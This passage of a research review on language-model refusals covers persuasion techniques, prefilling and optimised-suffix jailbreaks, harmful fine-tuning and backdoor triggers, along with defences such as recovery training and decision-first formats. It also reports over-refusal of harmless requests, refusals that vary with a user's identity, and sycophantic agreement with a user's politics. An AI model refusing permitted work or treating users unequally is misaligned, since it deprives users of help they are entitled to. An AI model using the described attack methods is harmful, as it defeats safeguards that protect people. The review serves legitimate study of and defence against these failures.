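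Suppressing the feature had a much smaller effect. The model still refused most of the 100 harmful commands it had refused before, giving harmful answers to eight and harmless answers to another 15. Without any intervention, it also refused 98 of 100 harmful requests phrased as statements. These results don't support Klerings and colleagues' description of grammatical form as a necessary condition for refusal. Phrasing a request as a command makes refusal more likely, in combination with signs of harm.

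The training data offer a plausible reason. Klerings and colleagues compared how often commands and questions appeared in the prompts used to train three open model families. Commands made up 81% to 87% at every stage of OLMo 3's post-training, 60% to 82% for Tülu 3 and 59% to 81% for Apertus.

### Balancing the data

If an imbalance in the data causes the problem, correcting it should help. Klerings and colleagues tested this by training three versions of the Llama-3.1-8B base model, each on a tenth of Tülu 3's SFT data. The training data for one version had no safety examples, the data for another had safety examples phrased as commands, and the data for the third had them in many grammatical forms.

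Safety examples phrased as commands lowered the attack success rate from 38% to 0% for commands, but only from 90% to 85% for conditionals. With varied examples, the rate for conditionals was 8%, and the rate for questions in the past tense fell from 58% to 10%. Scores on general tests of knowledge, reasoning and following instructions stayed about the same.

However, the attack success rate for commands rose from 0% to 23%. The varied set contained fewer harmful commands, while most of the ordinary training data was still commands that the model was supposed to obey. Klerings and colleagues summarise the improvement as a fall in the worst case from 85% to 8%, which compares the same grammatical form before and after. Across all forms, the worst case fell from 85% to 23%, which is still a large improvement. They used only a tenth of the data and suggest that using more might reduce the problem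 with commands.

Over-refusal can be reduced by adding harmless examples that resemble the harmful ones, as the pipeline in *How I Aligned Your Model* does. Xue and colleagues compared adding 248 harmless requests made from the harmful training data with adding about 22,000 general-purpose examples. Their Llama 3 model refused 96% of grade-school mathematics problems and 99% of database queries when trained with the general examples, but only 1% and 5% with the 248 matched ones. The matched examples also lowered the refusal rate on ordinary chat requests from 57% to 21%, though it had been only 5% before safety training.

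The general examples performed so badly that this setup can't be typical of commercial models, which can solve school mathematics. The comparison still shows that similarity to the harmful data can matter more than quantity. However, more attacks succeeded with matched examples. The attack success rate on SORRY-Bench was 8.0% with matched examples and 1.4% with general ones. When Xue and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead of SFT, the gap widened to 25.3% against 8.2%. They identified refusals by looking for typical phrases, so the exact rates could be too high or too low.

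Developers also need to know which patterns to balance. Researchers found the patterns involving grammatical form and invention questions by looking for them. Klerings and colleagues consider a perfectly balanced dataset unrealistic because any collection of text will have some bias. They present their retraining as a test of the cause, and suggest seeking a remedy in earlier stages of training or in methods that limit which internal features can influence a refusal.

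## Do the user's identity and persuasive wording change what is refused?

People wrote most of the text that language models learn from, and many models are also trained on human preference ratings. Both the text and the ratings reflect social habits, such as deferring to experts, trying to act consistently with what one has already agreed to, telling others what they want to hear and treating some groups differently from others. A model that has learned these habits may fulfil a request it would normally refuse if the user mentions a famous expert, or refuse a request from one user that it would fulfil for another.

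Studies have found that both the user's identity and persuasive wording can change what language models refuse. Persuasive wording still changes the answers of recent models, though less than in the first large experiment. Some persuasion techniques make certain models refuse more. Much of the evidence on users' identity comes from models released in 2024 or earlier. Nobody has yet shown where in training these tendencies arise.

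### Seven principles of persuasion

The psychologist Robert Cialdini sorts persuasion techniques into seven principles. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), which Cialdini co-wrote, tested all seven on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The researchers asked the model either to insult the user or to explain how to make lidocaine, a local anaesthetic. For each principle, they wrote a persuasive prompt and a control prompt of similar length and tone. For authority, the two prompts differed in whether the person vouching for the request was an expert. They ran 28,000 conversations at temperature 1, with 1,000 for each combination of request, principle and prompt type, and used a language model to judge the answers. On average, the model complied 33.3% of the time with the control prompts and 72.0% of the time with the persuasive ones.

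In a later, larger study, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which generate reasoning before they answer. This time every request was for help making one of six regulated substances, each from a different pharmacological category. The researchers ran 500 conversations for each combination of conditions, or 126,000 in total. Persuasion raised the average compliance rate from 35.3% to 51.3%.

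The table gives the compliance rate with the control prompt, then with the persuasive one.

| Principle | Insult, 2025 | Lidocaine, 2025 | Six substances, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority (an expert is behind the request) | 32% → 72% | 5% → 95% | 25% → 35% |
| Commitment (the model has already fulfilled a milder request) | 19% → 100% | 1% → 100% | 47% → 83% |
| Liking (the user praises the model) | 28% → 50% | 100% → 100% | 19% → 26% |
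| Reciprocity (the user has done the model a favour) | 12% → 23% | 85% → 92% | 24% → 31% |
| Scarcity (time is short) | 13% → 85% | 48% → 77% | 54% → 63% |
| Social proof (others do the same) | 90% → 96% | 1% → 18% | 57% → 76% |
| Unity (a shared identity or family tie) | 2% → 47% | 30% → 54% | 23% → 45% |

Compliance rates in the control columns vary as much as the persuasion effects do. GPT-4o mini explained how to make lidocaine in 0.7% to 99.9% of conversations, depending on the supposedly neutral wording around the question. Incidental wording therefore mattered at least as much as persuasion, and a different set of prompts could have produced a very different average effect. When Meincke and colleagues tried three more insults and two more drugs, the average increase in compliance was 28 percentage points instead of 39.

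The same problem limits the 2026 study. All 21 combinations of model and principle showed an increase, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. But repeating one pair of prompts thousands of times measures the effect of that pair precisely without showing that another appeal to authority would work equally well. Meincke and colleagues warn against ranking the principles by these results. Commitment accounts for about a third of the total effect, and the average increase across the other six principles is about 12 points.

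The compliance rates include partial answers, so the 51.3% figure overstates how often the models gave complete instructions. The judge distinguished full from partial compliance, and partial answers left out details such as exact measurements (Dolan, 2026, *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*). Human raters checked a sample of 70 conversations and broadly agreed with the judge.

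The effect in a single case can be far larger than the average. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance rose from 6% to 66% in one case when a family member rather than a stranger made the request. Across all models and substances, the same persuasion principle raised compliance by an average of 22 percentage points.

Obvious persuasion can also fail. The newer models sometimes identified the tactic in their reasoning, and Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that compliance then fell sharply. The researchers had to make some of the persuasive wording subtler, for instance by hiding the time pressure among routine details. The 16-point increase therefore reflects wording adapted to these models. Compliance may rise less for an ordinary user who tries flattery, or more for someone who tests many versions.

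### Consistency with an earlier answer

Commitment had the largest effect in the 2026 study. If the conversation already contains the model's answer to a milder request, another answer of the same kind is a likely continuation, which can explain the effect without a human-like motive.

A refusal in the conversation might make another refusal more likely in the same way. Jordan (2026) tested this in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, using a technique that works on people. The requester makes an excessive request, which the other person refuses, and then asks for less. In the original 1975 field experiment, 50.0% of people agreed to the smaller request after refusing the larger one, compared with 16.7% of those who heard only the smaller one.

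Language models, mainly GPT-5.6 Sol, helped write the experiment's 60 mild questions from a human-designed template. Each question asked for an opinion on which institution of a certain kind deserved a particular criticism. The larger request was for a ranking of all such institutions, presented as objective fact, with abuse for anyone who disagreed. In August 2026, nine models received each question ten times in every condition. An answer counted as compliance only if two judges from other companies agreed.

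| Model | Asked directly | After a harmless question | After the larger request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 17.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 32.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 37.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
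| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% |

The technique raised compliance on four Anthropic models and lowered it on Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The changes for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash were too small to be statistically significant. A harmless opening question lowered compliance on all nine models, so using it as the only control would have made the technique look far more effective than it was.

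Jordan also tried making a larger request on an unrelated subject first. This raised compliance only on Opus 5 and Opus 4.5 and lowered it significantly on five other models. On every model, compliance was 0.7 to 22.8 points higher after the related request than after the unrelated one. Asking for less of the same thing therefore helps, but in some models having just refused a request lowers compliance by more.

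Jordan proposes that models stay consistent with what they have refused to do. A model that has declined to present a ranking as fact can still offer an opinion without contradicting itself, but writing shorter instructions would contradict a refusal to write instructions. This fits a second experiment on requests from public test sets that the models refused only some of the time. Most of those requests asked for something usable, such as instructions or code, and the technique didn't significantly raise compliance on any of the six models tested. On Opus 5, compliance fell by 13.3 points. Jordan based the explanation on the models' answers alone, without access to their internal activity.

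### Claims of authority can backfire

Models can refuse legitimate requests more often when the user claims to have permission. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, studied 2,390 legitimate requests from a competition in which students defend computer systems against professional attackers. The models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, refused 21.8% of the requests that mentioned authorisation or the competition and 11.6% of the rest. Among requests containing words associated with attacks, the rates were 50.0% with such a mention and 28.7% without one.

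The students chose their own wording and may have mentioned their authorisation mainly when a request sounded suspicious. The overall refusal rate implies that only about 6% of requests mentioned it. When Campbell and colleagues had the prompts reworded to remove the claim of authorisation, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence that the claim itself matters, although rewording can change other things about a prompt. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to associate claims of authorisation with jailbreaks, where they are often false, or that justifying a request marks it as sensitive.

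Appeals to authority may have a different effect when they are not used as an excuse. *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in Large Language Model Instructions* (2026) tested instruction-following rather than refusals, comparing persuasive prefixes with meaningless filler text. Appeals to authority produced higher compliance than social proof in all five models tested. Social proof had the larger effect in the 2026 persuasion study, which is another reason not to treat either result as a general ranking.

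### Small models and mild requests

The 2025 persuasion study can fairly be criticized for using small or old models and requests that hardly matter. A model that insults a user on request does little harm, and lidocaine is a common medicine. In a pilot with the larger GPT-4o, persuasion raised compliance in only half of the cases, because in the others the model nearly always refused or nearly always complied.

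The 2026 study partly answers the objection by testing newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on more serious requests, but all three companies offer larger models than the ones tested. Meincke and colleagues also chose substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied. This made an effect easier to detect, but it does not show whether persuasion works on requests that models refuse almost every time.

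Jordan tested larger models, but only on mild questions and on requests that the models already answered some of the time. Nearly all of the questions in the main experiment are ones that models may refuse even though refusing protects no one. Jordan notes that OpenAI's published rules advise against using the topic as a reason to refuse such questions. The 36.5-point increase on Opus 5 is therefore not evidence of a dangerous jailbreak.

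Commitment gives more reason for concern. Jordan cites studies from 2024 and 2025 in which conversations that escalated from innocent to harmful requests had average attack success rates of 84% to 94%. Both research groups tested GPT-5 mini, so their results on that model can be compared directly. The commitment technique raised the share of answers that were not refusals from 32.7% to 65.8%, while asking for less after a refusal had no significant effect.

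Model size alone doesn't explain which models resist persuasion. In *Measuring Pragmatic Influence*, the smallest model, Mistral-7B, complied least often with appeals to authority (20.5%), and Qwen-235B complied most often (67.7%). Jordan found no consistent relationship between capability and resistance either. No one appears to have published an independent replication of the seven-principle experiment, and the largest current models haven't been tested on all seven principles with seriously harmful requests.

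### Agreement with the user's politics

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user, usually shows in the content of answers but can also affect refusals. Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, had GPT-3.5 write short self-introductions for imaginary American users, five for each identity. They placed an introduction before each request and used GPT-4o to label more than 225,000 answers. They kept only requests that the model refused for some introductions but not for others, so the refusal rates are higher than in ordinary use.

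Sycophancy affected whether the model would argue for a political position. The model refused requests for a conservative argument or policy 44% of the time for conservative users and 76% for liberal users. It refused requests for a liberal argument or policy 68% of the time for conservative users and 40% for liberal users. Refusal rates for restricted information, such as how to do something illegal, did not differ significantly by the user's politics, so sycophancy apparently did not affect them.

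Li and colleagues then tested whether the model treated other identities as politically coded. They calculated

C(Q) = average over the users q in group Q of [ρ(r_q, r_con) − ρ(r_q, r_lib)]

Here r_q is the list of refusal rates for user q, one for each request, and r_con and r_lib are the average lists for openly conservative and openly liberal users. The correlation ρ measures how closely two lists rise and fall together. A higher C means that the pattern of refusals for a group is more like the conservative pattern.

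By this measure, the model treated older users as more conservative than younger ones, men as more conservative than women, and White users as more conservative than Black users. The more conservative an American football team's real supporters were, the more the refusals for an imaginary fan of that team resembled those for a conservative, with a correlation of 0.42. These patterns match American voting habits, which suggests that GPT-3.5 had learned associations between politics and apparently unrelated facts about a person. GPT-3.5 also wrote the introductions, so they may have contained some of the political cues.

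### Age, gender, ethnicity and education

The same experiment found more refusals of restricted information for women than for men, for younger than for older users, and for Asian Americans than for other ethnic groups. This evidence is weaker than the political result. When Li and colleagues compared two sets of introductions for the same ethnic group, refusals of restricted information differed significantly between the sets, so details of the five invented people can produce what looks like a difference between groups. The introductions also differed in ways unrelated to the comparison. Those for Asian American users always named a country the family had come from, while those for White users might not.

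Education and command of English affected refusals in another experiment. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put short biographies of the user before multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. Claude 3 Opus refused to answer almost 11% of the time for less educated users who were not native speakers of English, compared with 3.61% when there was no biography. GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B showed no such increase. These were all over-refusals, because the questions were harmless and Claude could answer them for other users. Several of the biographies were caricatures, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge, and this may have exaggerated the effect.

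No one appears to have published a replication of either study on newer models. More recent work reports uneven refusals, but mostly in different settings. In *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), 706 prompts were refused under some stated identities and answered under others. Random sampling alone could produce such mixed results, but refusal rates on these prompts also differed significantly between users described as Black and users described as White. Because the comparison covers only prompts with mixed results, it doesn't show how often the problem occurs overall.

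Models differ widely in how personas affect their refusals. In *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), models refused harmless tasks 14.68% of the time on average when the prompt included a demographic persona, well above the rate without one. With a Black persona, some models never refused and others refused 40% of the time. *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) had models play women of different backgrounds answering a survey about abortion. Only Llama 3.1 8B refused, and its refusal rate depended strongly on the woman's background. This result is only indirect evidence of how models treat real users, because the identity was assigned to the model rather than the user.

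Merely naming a group may sometimes trigger a refusal. According to *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), a version of Llama 3 8B refused to respond to a simple statement that Judaism was the speaker's heritage, on the grounds that it might cause offence. In the same audit, smaller and regional models often had larger differences between groups than frontier models.

### Where the tendencies could come from

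Meincke and colleagues suggest that persuasion works because of both pre-training and human feedback. In books and online conversations, an expert's request or a returned favour often comes before agreement, so a model learns to agree more often after such cues. Raters then reward answers that seem polite and cooperative, which may strengthen the pattern. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that citing a survey of people made models more likely to comply, while citing a survey of AI systems had no effect. That would be consistent with the tendency coming from human text, but they gave no figures.

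Preference training could produce sycophancy if raters favour answers that confirm their own views. Even a small bias would matter, because under the RLHF formula the odds of an answer change exponentially with its reward. In the earlier invented example, a reward gap of 2 points cut the probability of a harmful answer to 1.2%. If raters were slightly more lenient when the user had praised the model, and the gap shrank to 1.5 points, the probability would be 3.2%, nearly three times as high.

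Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that refusals differ between groups because the training text contains prejudice and because raters reward a model for withholding an answer that a user might misunderstand. Some of Claude's refusals did cite the user's background as the reason. A simpler possibility is that hateful requests often name a group, so safety training could tie the name to refusal, whoever the user is. The same kind of spurious correlation makes harmless words trigger refusals.

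No one has tested these explanations by changing the preference data and retraining the model, as Xiao and Aranguri did with OLMo 2. The main persuasion and identity experiments used finished commercial models, whose training stages outsiders cannot compare. Li and colleagues could not tell whether GPT-3.5's refusals came from the model itself or from a separate filter.

In Jordan's experiment, compliance rose by 36.5 points in Opus 5 and fell by 23.0 in Gemini 3.1 Pro. Differences in post-training are a more likely cause than pre-training alone, since companies train their models on broadly similar human text. Post-training would also have to differ within companies, because Haiku 4.5's compliance moved in the opposite direction from that of Anthropic's four larger models.

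## Why do the first words of an answer matter so much?

An answer that opens with an apology usually continues as a refusal, and one that opens with cheerful agreement usually fulfils the request. Safety training can therefore teach a model to refuse by changing little more than its opening words. Qi, Panda and colleagues called this shallow alignment in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) and argued that it underlies several kinds of jailbreak that had seemed unrelated.

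Their experiments used small versions of Llama 2 and Gemma, open models from 2023 and 2024. Newer open models still tend to fulfil harmful requests when someone else writes the start of the answer. No public study appears to have measured how far into an answer the effect of safety training reaches in the leading commercial models.

### A base model with a borrowed apology

Qi and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful requests, and 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". A Gemma model began 96.7% of its answers with "I am unable".

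The Llama 2 base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time in one test. When it had to continue from a stock refusal opening, the rate fell to 14.4% with "I apologize" and 2.1% with "I apologize, but I cannot". The same method lowered the Gemma base model's rate from 85.4% to as little as 1.0%. GPT-4 scored the answers on a five-point scale, and only the highest score counted as harmful, so these rates leave out milder harm.

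The base models presumably learned from ordinary text that people who begin by declining a request rarely go on to fulfil it. Safety training can therefore take a shortcut, making a few opening words of refusal more likely and relying on what the model learned in pre-training for the rest.

### Measuring the change at each token

To find out whether the finished models had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared each one with its base model, position by position. For a request x and the part of an answer before position t, they calculated the KL divergence between the two models' probabilities for the next token:

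D_t = sum over all tokens v of π_aligned(v | x, y₁…y_{t−1}) × log [π_aligned(v | x, y₁…y_{t−1}) / π_base(v | x, y₁…y_{t−1})]

Suppose the base model opens agreeably 90% of the time and apologetically 10% of the time, and safety training changes this to 1% and 99%. The divergence at the first position is then 0.99 × log(0.99/0.10) + 0.01 × log(0.01/0.90), or about 2.2 with natural logarithms. The divergence is zero at a later position where both models give every token the same probability.

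The researchers made this comparison token by token on harmful answers that a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote. For both Llama 2 and Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. Once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained models therefore continued it much as their base models would have.

### Why training stops at the opening

Qi and colleagues attribute the pattern to the training data. People write the example answers for supervised fine-tuning, and they wouldn't naturally write half of a harmful answer and then refuse. Reinforcement learning scores only the model's own answers. Once the model opens nearly every answer to a harmful request with an apology, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so training has little chance to penalise what would follow one.

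The KL penalty in RLHF may also contribute, according to Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*. The penalty applies to the divergence of the whole answer, which is the sum of the average divergences at each position. If changing the first few tokens is enough to earn the reward, training doesn't favor further changes, because they would only add to the penalty.

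However, the penalty cannot be the whole explanation. In the exact solution of the RLHF formula, the probability of every answer, including one that begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal, depends on that answer's own reward. In the earlier invented example, the reward changed the odds by a factor of about 55. If the base model switched to a refusal after a harmful opening 1% of the time, and such an answer received the same reward as an ordinary refusal, the exact solution would raise that rate to about 36%. Real training falls short of this because it hardly ever samples such answers.

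Suppressing the opening is enough to make a harmful answer rare. Its probability is a product:

π(h | x) = π(h₁ | x) × π(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁)

Here h is the harmful answer and h₁ its first token. Qi and colleagues give the extreme case in which training pushes the first factor, the probability of h₁, to 0 but leaves the second, the probability of the rest given h₁, at 1. The harmful answer then has a probability of 0 and the model looks perfectly safe, but the rest of the answer is certain to follow if h₁ ever appears. In an invented example, the factors are 0.7 and 0.9 before safety training, so the harmful answer has a probability of 63%. Training cuts the first factor to 0.001, which lowers that probability to 0.09%. If someone else supplies the first token, the probability that the rest follows is still 90%.

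### When someone else writes the opening

Qi and colleagues tested this by supplying the first few tokens of a harmful answer and letting Llama-2-7B-Chat write the rest, a technique called prefilling. The attack success rate was 42.1% with five supplied tokens and 57.0% with 40, so most of the effect came from the first five. For comparison, even the base model, which had no safety training, gave answers with the highest harm score to only 68.6% of the same requests.

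Anyone who runs an open model can write the first words of its answer. Users of a hosted service can do this only if the company offers the option, as Anthropic did in 2024.

Other attacks get the model to open agreeably without writing the opening for it. Some add a suffix after a harmful request, using text that a computer search has optimised to make the model likely to begin by agreeing. The search usually targets only the opening, because the rest of the answer tends to follow from it. The instruction to open agreeably that Wei and colleagues tested on GPT-4 relies on the same tendency. Random sampling can also produce an unusual opening.

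### Training a model to recover

If models are vulnerable because they never see a refusal follow a harmful beginning, developcan write examples that show one. Qi and colleagues built such "safety recovery examples" from 256 harmful requests. Each example contains a request, the first k tokens of a harmful answer, and a refusal that starts abruptly where the harmful text stops. Human writers and the model itself would not normally produce such text because it is incoherent.

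Training minimises

α × average of [−log π(r | x, h₁…h_k)] + (1 − α) × average of [−log π(y′ | x′)]

The first term makes the refusal more likely after the harmful beginning. In half the cases k is 0, which gives an ordinary refusal example, and in the rest k is a random number from 1 to 100. The second term uses harmless requests x′ with the model's own earlier answers y′, so that the model keeps answering them as before. The researchers set α to 0.2.

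| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Before recovery training | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 tokens supplied | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 tokens supplied | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised suffix, same 330 requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised suffix, requests from AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |

The training also increased the divergence from the base model at later positions, as intended, and lowered the attack success rate under varied sampling settings. Answers to ordinary requests became slightly worse. In AlpacaEval, which uses a judge to compare a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, the win rate fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. AlpacaEval measures the quality of ordinary answers, so this result provides little evidence about over-refusal.

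The most impressive results are for supplied openings, but that test was also the closest to the training. The model had practised recovering from up to 100 harmful tokens, and the test supplied at most 40. Suffixes are a harder test because the training contained none. A suffix also stays in the prompt and can influence every token of the answer, which may be why recovery training helped less. The suffix figures deliberately show a bad case, since they average the three most successful of ten searches.

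Meta had not released its safety data for Llama 2, so the researchers could only add recovery examples to a finished model. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if a developer used such examples throughout post-training.

### Why a little fine-tuning undoes refusals

People often fine-tune a finished model on their own data, and this can remove its refusals. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The share of harmful answers to separate test requests rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

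Shallow alignment helps to explain the speed. Fine-tuning minimises −log π(y_t) for each token of the example answer, so the tokens the model rates least probable produce the largest updates. If the model gives the first token of a harmful answer a probability of 0.1%, that token contributes a loss of 6.9, whereas a later token with a probability of 50% contributes 0.7. In the researchers' training run, the first few tokens had by far the largest losses and updates, and the fine-tuned model differed most from the original at those positions. Refusals also depended mainly on those positions.

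Harmless data can do similar damage. Training on summaries of chat conversations raised the share of harmful answers from 1.5% to 22.1% in the first ten steps, and more than 600 steps brought it only to 25.5%. Qi and colleagues hypothesize that safety-trained models are very confident of opening ordinary answers with a cheerful phrase. Because the summaries don't start with one, they think the first updates are large and may also disturb the refusal openings.

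To protect the opening, the researchers changed the fine-tuning objective so that it holds back tokens whose probability has already risen too far. Let ρ_t be the probability of the example's token at position t in the model under training, divided by its probability in the original safety-trained model. The new objective multiplies the usual update for that token by

w_t = 2 / (1 + ρ_t^β_t)

As in the RLHF formula, β sets how strongly the objective limits movement away from the starting model, but here it has a separate value for each token position. At the start of fine-tuning ρ is 1, so w is 1 and updates are their usual size. If a token has become ten times as likely as it was in the starting model, a β of 2 cuts its update to 2% of the usual size, while a β of 0.1 leaves 89%. Qi and colleagues used 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for all later ones, so the model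 could still learn the content of the new answers.

They also used smaller updates for the first ten steps, a common precaution. The table gives the share of harmful answers after fine-tuning with and without each change.

| Data used to fine-tune Llama-2-7B-Chat | Usual objective | Usual, slow start | Constrained | Constrained, slow start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% |
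| Examples that teach blind obedience | 79.5% | 44.8% | 69.6% | 8.1% |
| Harmful answers tied to a secret trigger (trigger present) | 90.9% | 80.5% | 9.7% | 10.9% |
| Summaries of chat conversations | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.9% | 3.1% | 2.0% |

The paper mainly compares the usual objective without a slow start to the constrained objective with one, and this makes the constraint look more important than it was for harmless data. The slow start alone produced nearly all of the benefit on the conversation summaries, but it had no effect by itself on the harmful examples, where the constraint was essential.

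Putting the constraint mainly on the first five tokens also mattered. With a weak constraint on every token, 86.2% of answers were harmful after training on the harmful examples. A strong constraint on every token cut this to 0.5% but prevented the model from learning, so its accuracy on school mathematics was 2.1%. With the uneven constraint, accuracy was 37.4%, compared with 41.7% under ordinary fine-tuning.

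Recovery training alone gave some protection. After ordinary fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples, the model with recovery training gave harmful answers 55.2% of the time, compared with 88.9% for the model without it. The constrained objective can help a company that fine-tunes models for customers, but it doesn't protect against someone who has downloaded the weights, because that person chooses the objective.

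### Do newer models still work this way?

Attacks that supply the first words of a model's answer still work. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tested more than 20 variants in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*. They found that such attacks consistently worked against all the major current open-weight models, although some reasoning models resisted generic openings. Developers of open models had evidently not solved the problem two years after Qi and colleagues proposed recovery training, though they may not have tried that method.

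A model may still carry an internal signal that an answer is harmful while it continues writing it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes a method that inserts the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer. The model's internal activity at those tokens distinguishes harmful from harmless text, and the distinction becomes clearer as the answer gets longer. A program that inserts the tokens while the model is writing can therefore stop harmful text at any point in the answer. This fits the earlier finding that a model can carry a signal for harmfulness without a signal for refusal.

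The public evidence on commercial models concerns only the wording of their refusals. Gu and colleagues recorded the first token of refusals from eight models. In the revised version of their paper, every refusal from GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.0, Gemini 3.5 Flash and the open model DeepSeek-V3.2 began with "I". Gu and colleagues conclude that advanced models compress complex safety decisions into a single initial token.

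That conclusion goes well beyond the data. "I" is a natural first word for a refusal in English, so a model could use it just as often even if safety training had changed its answers well past the first few words. Many helpful answers also start with "I". The uniform first word doesn't show how far into an answer the effect of training extends. Measuring that would require comparing the model with its base version, or at least starting its answers with supplied openings of different lengths.

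### Forcing a single token

Gu and colleagues built a defence on the fact that a model's refusals tend to open with the same words, which they call safety trigger tokens. Their method collects 72 refusals from a model, counts how often each first token occurs, and draws the first token of every future answer from those counts. The model writes the rest as usual. Nearly every answer then begins with "I", including answers to harmless requests.

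Starting the answer to a harmful request with the token "I" rules out the most direct agreeable openings and makes the usual refusal more likely. The token isn't a refusal by itself, since the model can continue with "I'd be happy to help" after a harmless request.

The researchers tested the method on four open models and eight kinds of attack. On Vicuna-7B, a model from 2023, the success rate of optimised suffixes fell from 98% to 0%. Attacks that wrap a rewritten request in another task were more resistant, and the success rate of one of them fell from 100% to 46%. On Qwen2.5-7B, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the whole prompt still succeeded 34% of the time, down from 78%. The researchers measured these rates by searching the answers for refusal phrases. Two people checked samples of the answers that this search had counted as harmless and found no harmful continuations.

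They also designed an attack that someone who knew about the defence might use, optimising suffixes so that a reply starting with "I" would continue as an offer of help. None of the 20 attempts succeeded on any of the four models. In one example, Llama 2 said it was happy to help and then refused. So even in an old model, an agreeable opening does not always decide the answer. The test was small, and the researchers optimised the suffixes only against Llama 2 before trying them on the other models.

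Forcing more of the refusal made ordinary answers much worse and improved safety only slightly. On Llama 2, ratings for ordinary answers fell by about 1.5% with one forced token, 11% with two and 24% with four. Even one forced token made some models perform worse. Gemma 2 refused 20.8% of harmless XSTest requests, up from 12.0%, and Qwen2.5 solved 63.4% of programming problems, down from 72.0%, even after a program had stripped out the extra introductory text. Gu and colleagues call the loss on code and mathematics extremely marginal, which is fair for mathematics, where scores barely changed, but not for code.

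### Putting a decision first

Forcing an answer to start with "I" influences the rest of it without stating a decision. In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to state a decision before replying. The model first writes a short assessment of what the user wants and whether it could cause harm, then a label for complying or refusing, and then the reply. This method uses the outsized influence of an answer's start as a defence.

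The researchers targeted attacks that spread a harmful request over several messages. They argue that the attacker steers the conversation until the model naturally begins its answer by agreeing, so the stock refusal never appears. The large commitment effect in the persuasion experiments is consistent with this.

Researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning on equal numbers of harmful and harmless conversations. In one version, the model earns a reward of 1 if the label in its last turn correctly marks the conversation as harmful or harmless and a reply follows, and 0 otherwise. This version needs no judge, because it is already known which conversations are harmful. The reply is required because a model could otherwise earn the reward on harmful conversations by writing the refusal label and stopping. In another version, a judge scores the reply, and the model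 may also choose to redirect the user to something safe.

The table gives the average share of safe answers on five sets of multi-message attacks, followed by the share of harmless requests refused on XSTest and on XSB, a similar collection.

| Model and version | Safe under attack | Refused, XSTest | Refused, XSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no defence | 59.9% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Format only, without training | 66.3% | 8.0% | 33.8% |
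| Trained on the label | 90.4% | 20.4% | 54.4% |
| Trained with a judge | 92.9% | 21.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, no defence | 46.1% | 7.2% | 15.6% |
| Format only, without training | 71.8% | 14.8% | 37.9% |
| Trained on the label | 93.4% | 26.4% | 56.8% |
| Trained with a judge | 87.6% | 16.8% | 42.6% |

The gain in safety is large. The strongest competing method that Ma and colleagues trained on the same data reached 86.3% on Llama and 85.7% on Qwen. Even after training, the models did worst on conversations written by human attackers, giving safe answers 58.5% to 75.2% of the time. Ma and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as modest, but refusing around half of the harmless requests in XSB is a serious loss. Some competing methods over-refused at similar rates.

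Several tests suggest that the label influences the reply. Removing the label from the format, while keeping the assessment, reduced safety more than any other change, and the model then did worse on the human-written attacks than it did with no defence. The researchers also overwrote the label in 104 conversations. With a refusal label, even the untrained models answered safely every time, much as the base models did in 2024 when their answers started with an apology. A compliance label made the untrained models far less safe, but the trained models stayed much safer than the untrained ones, so training had changed the reply as well as the label.

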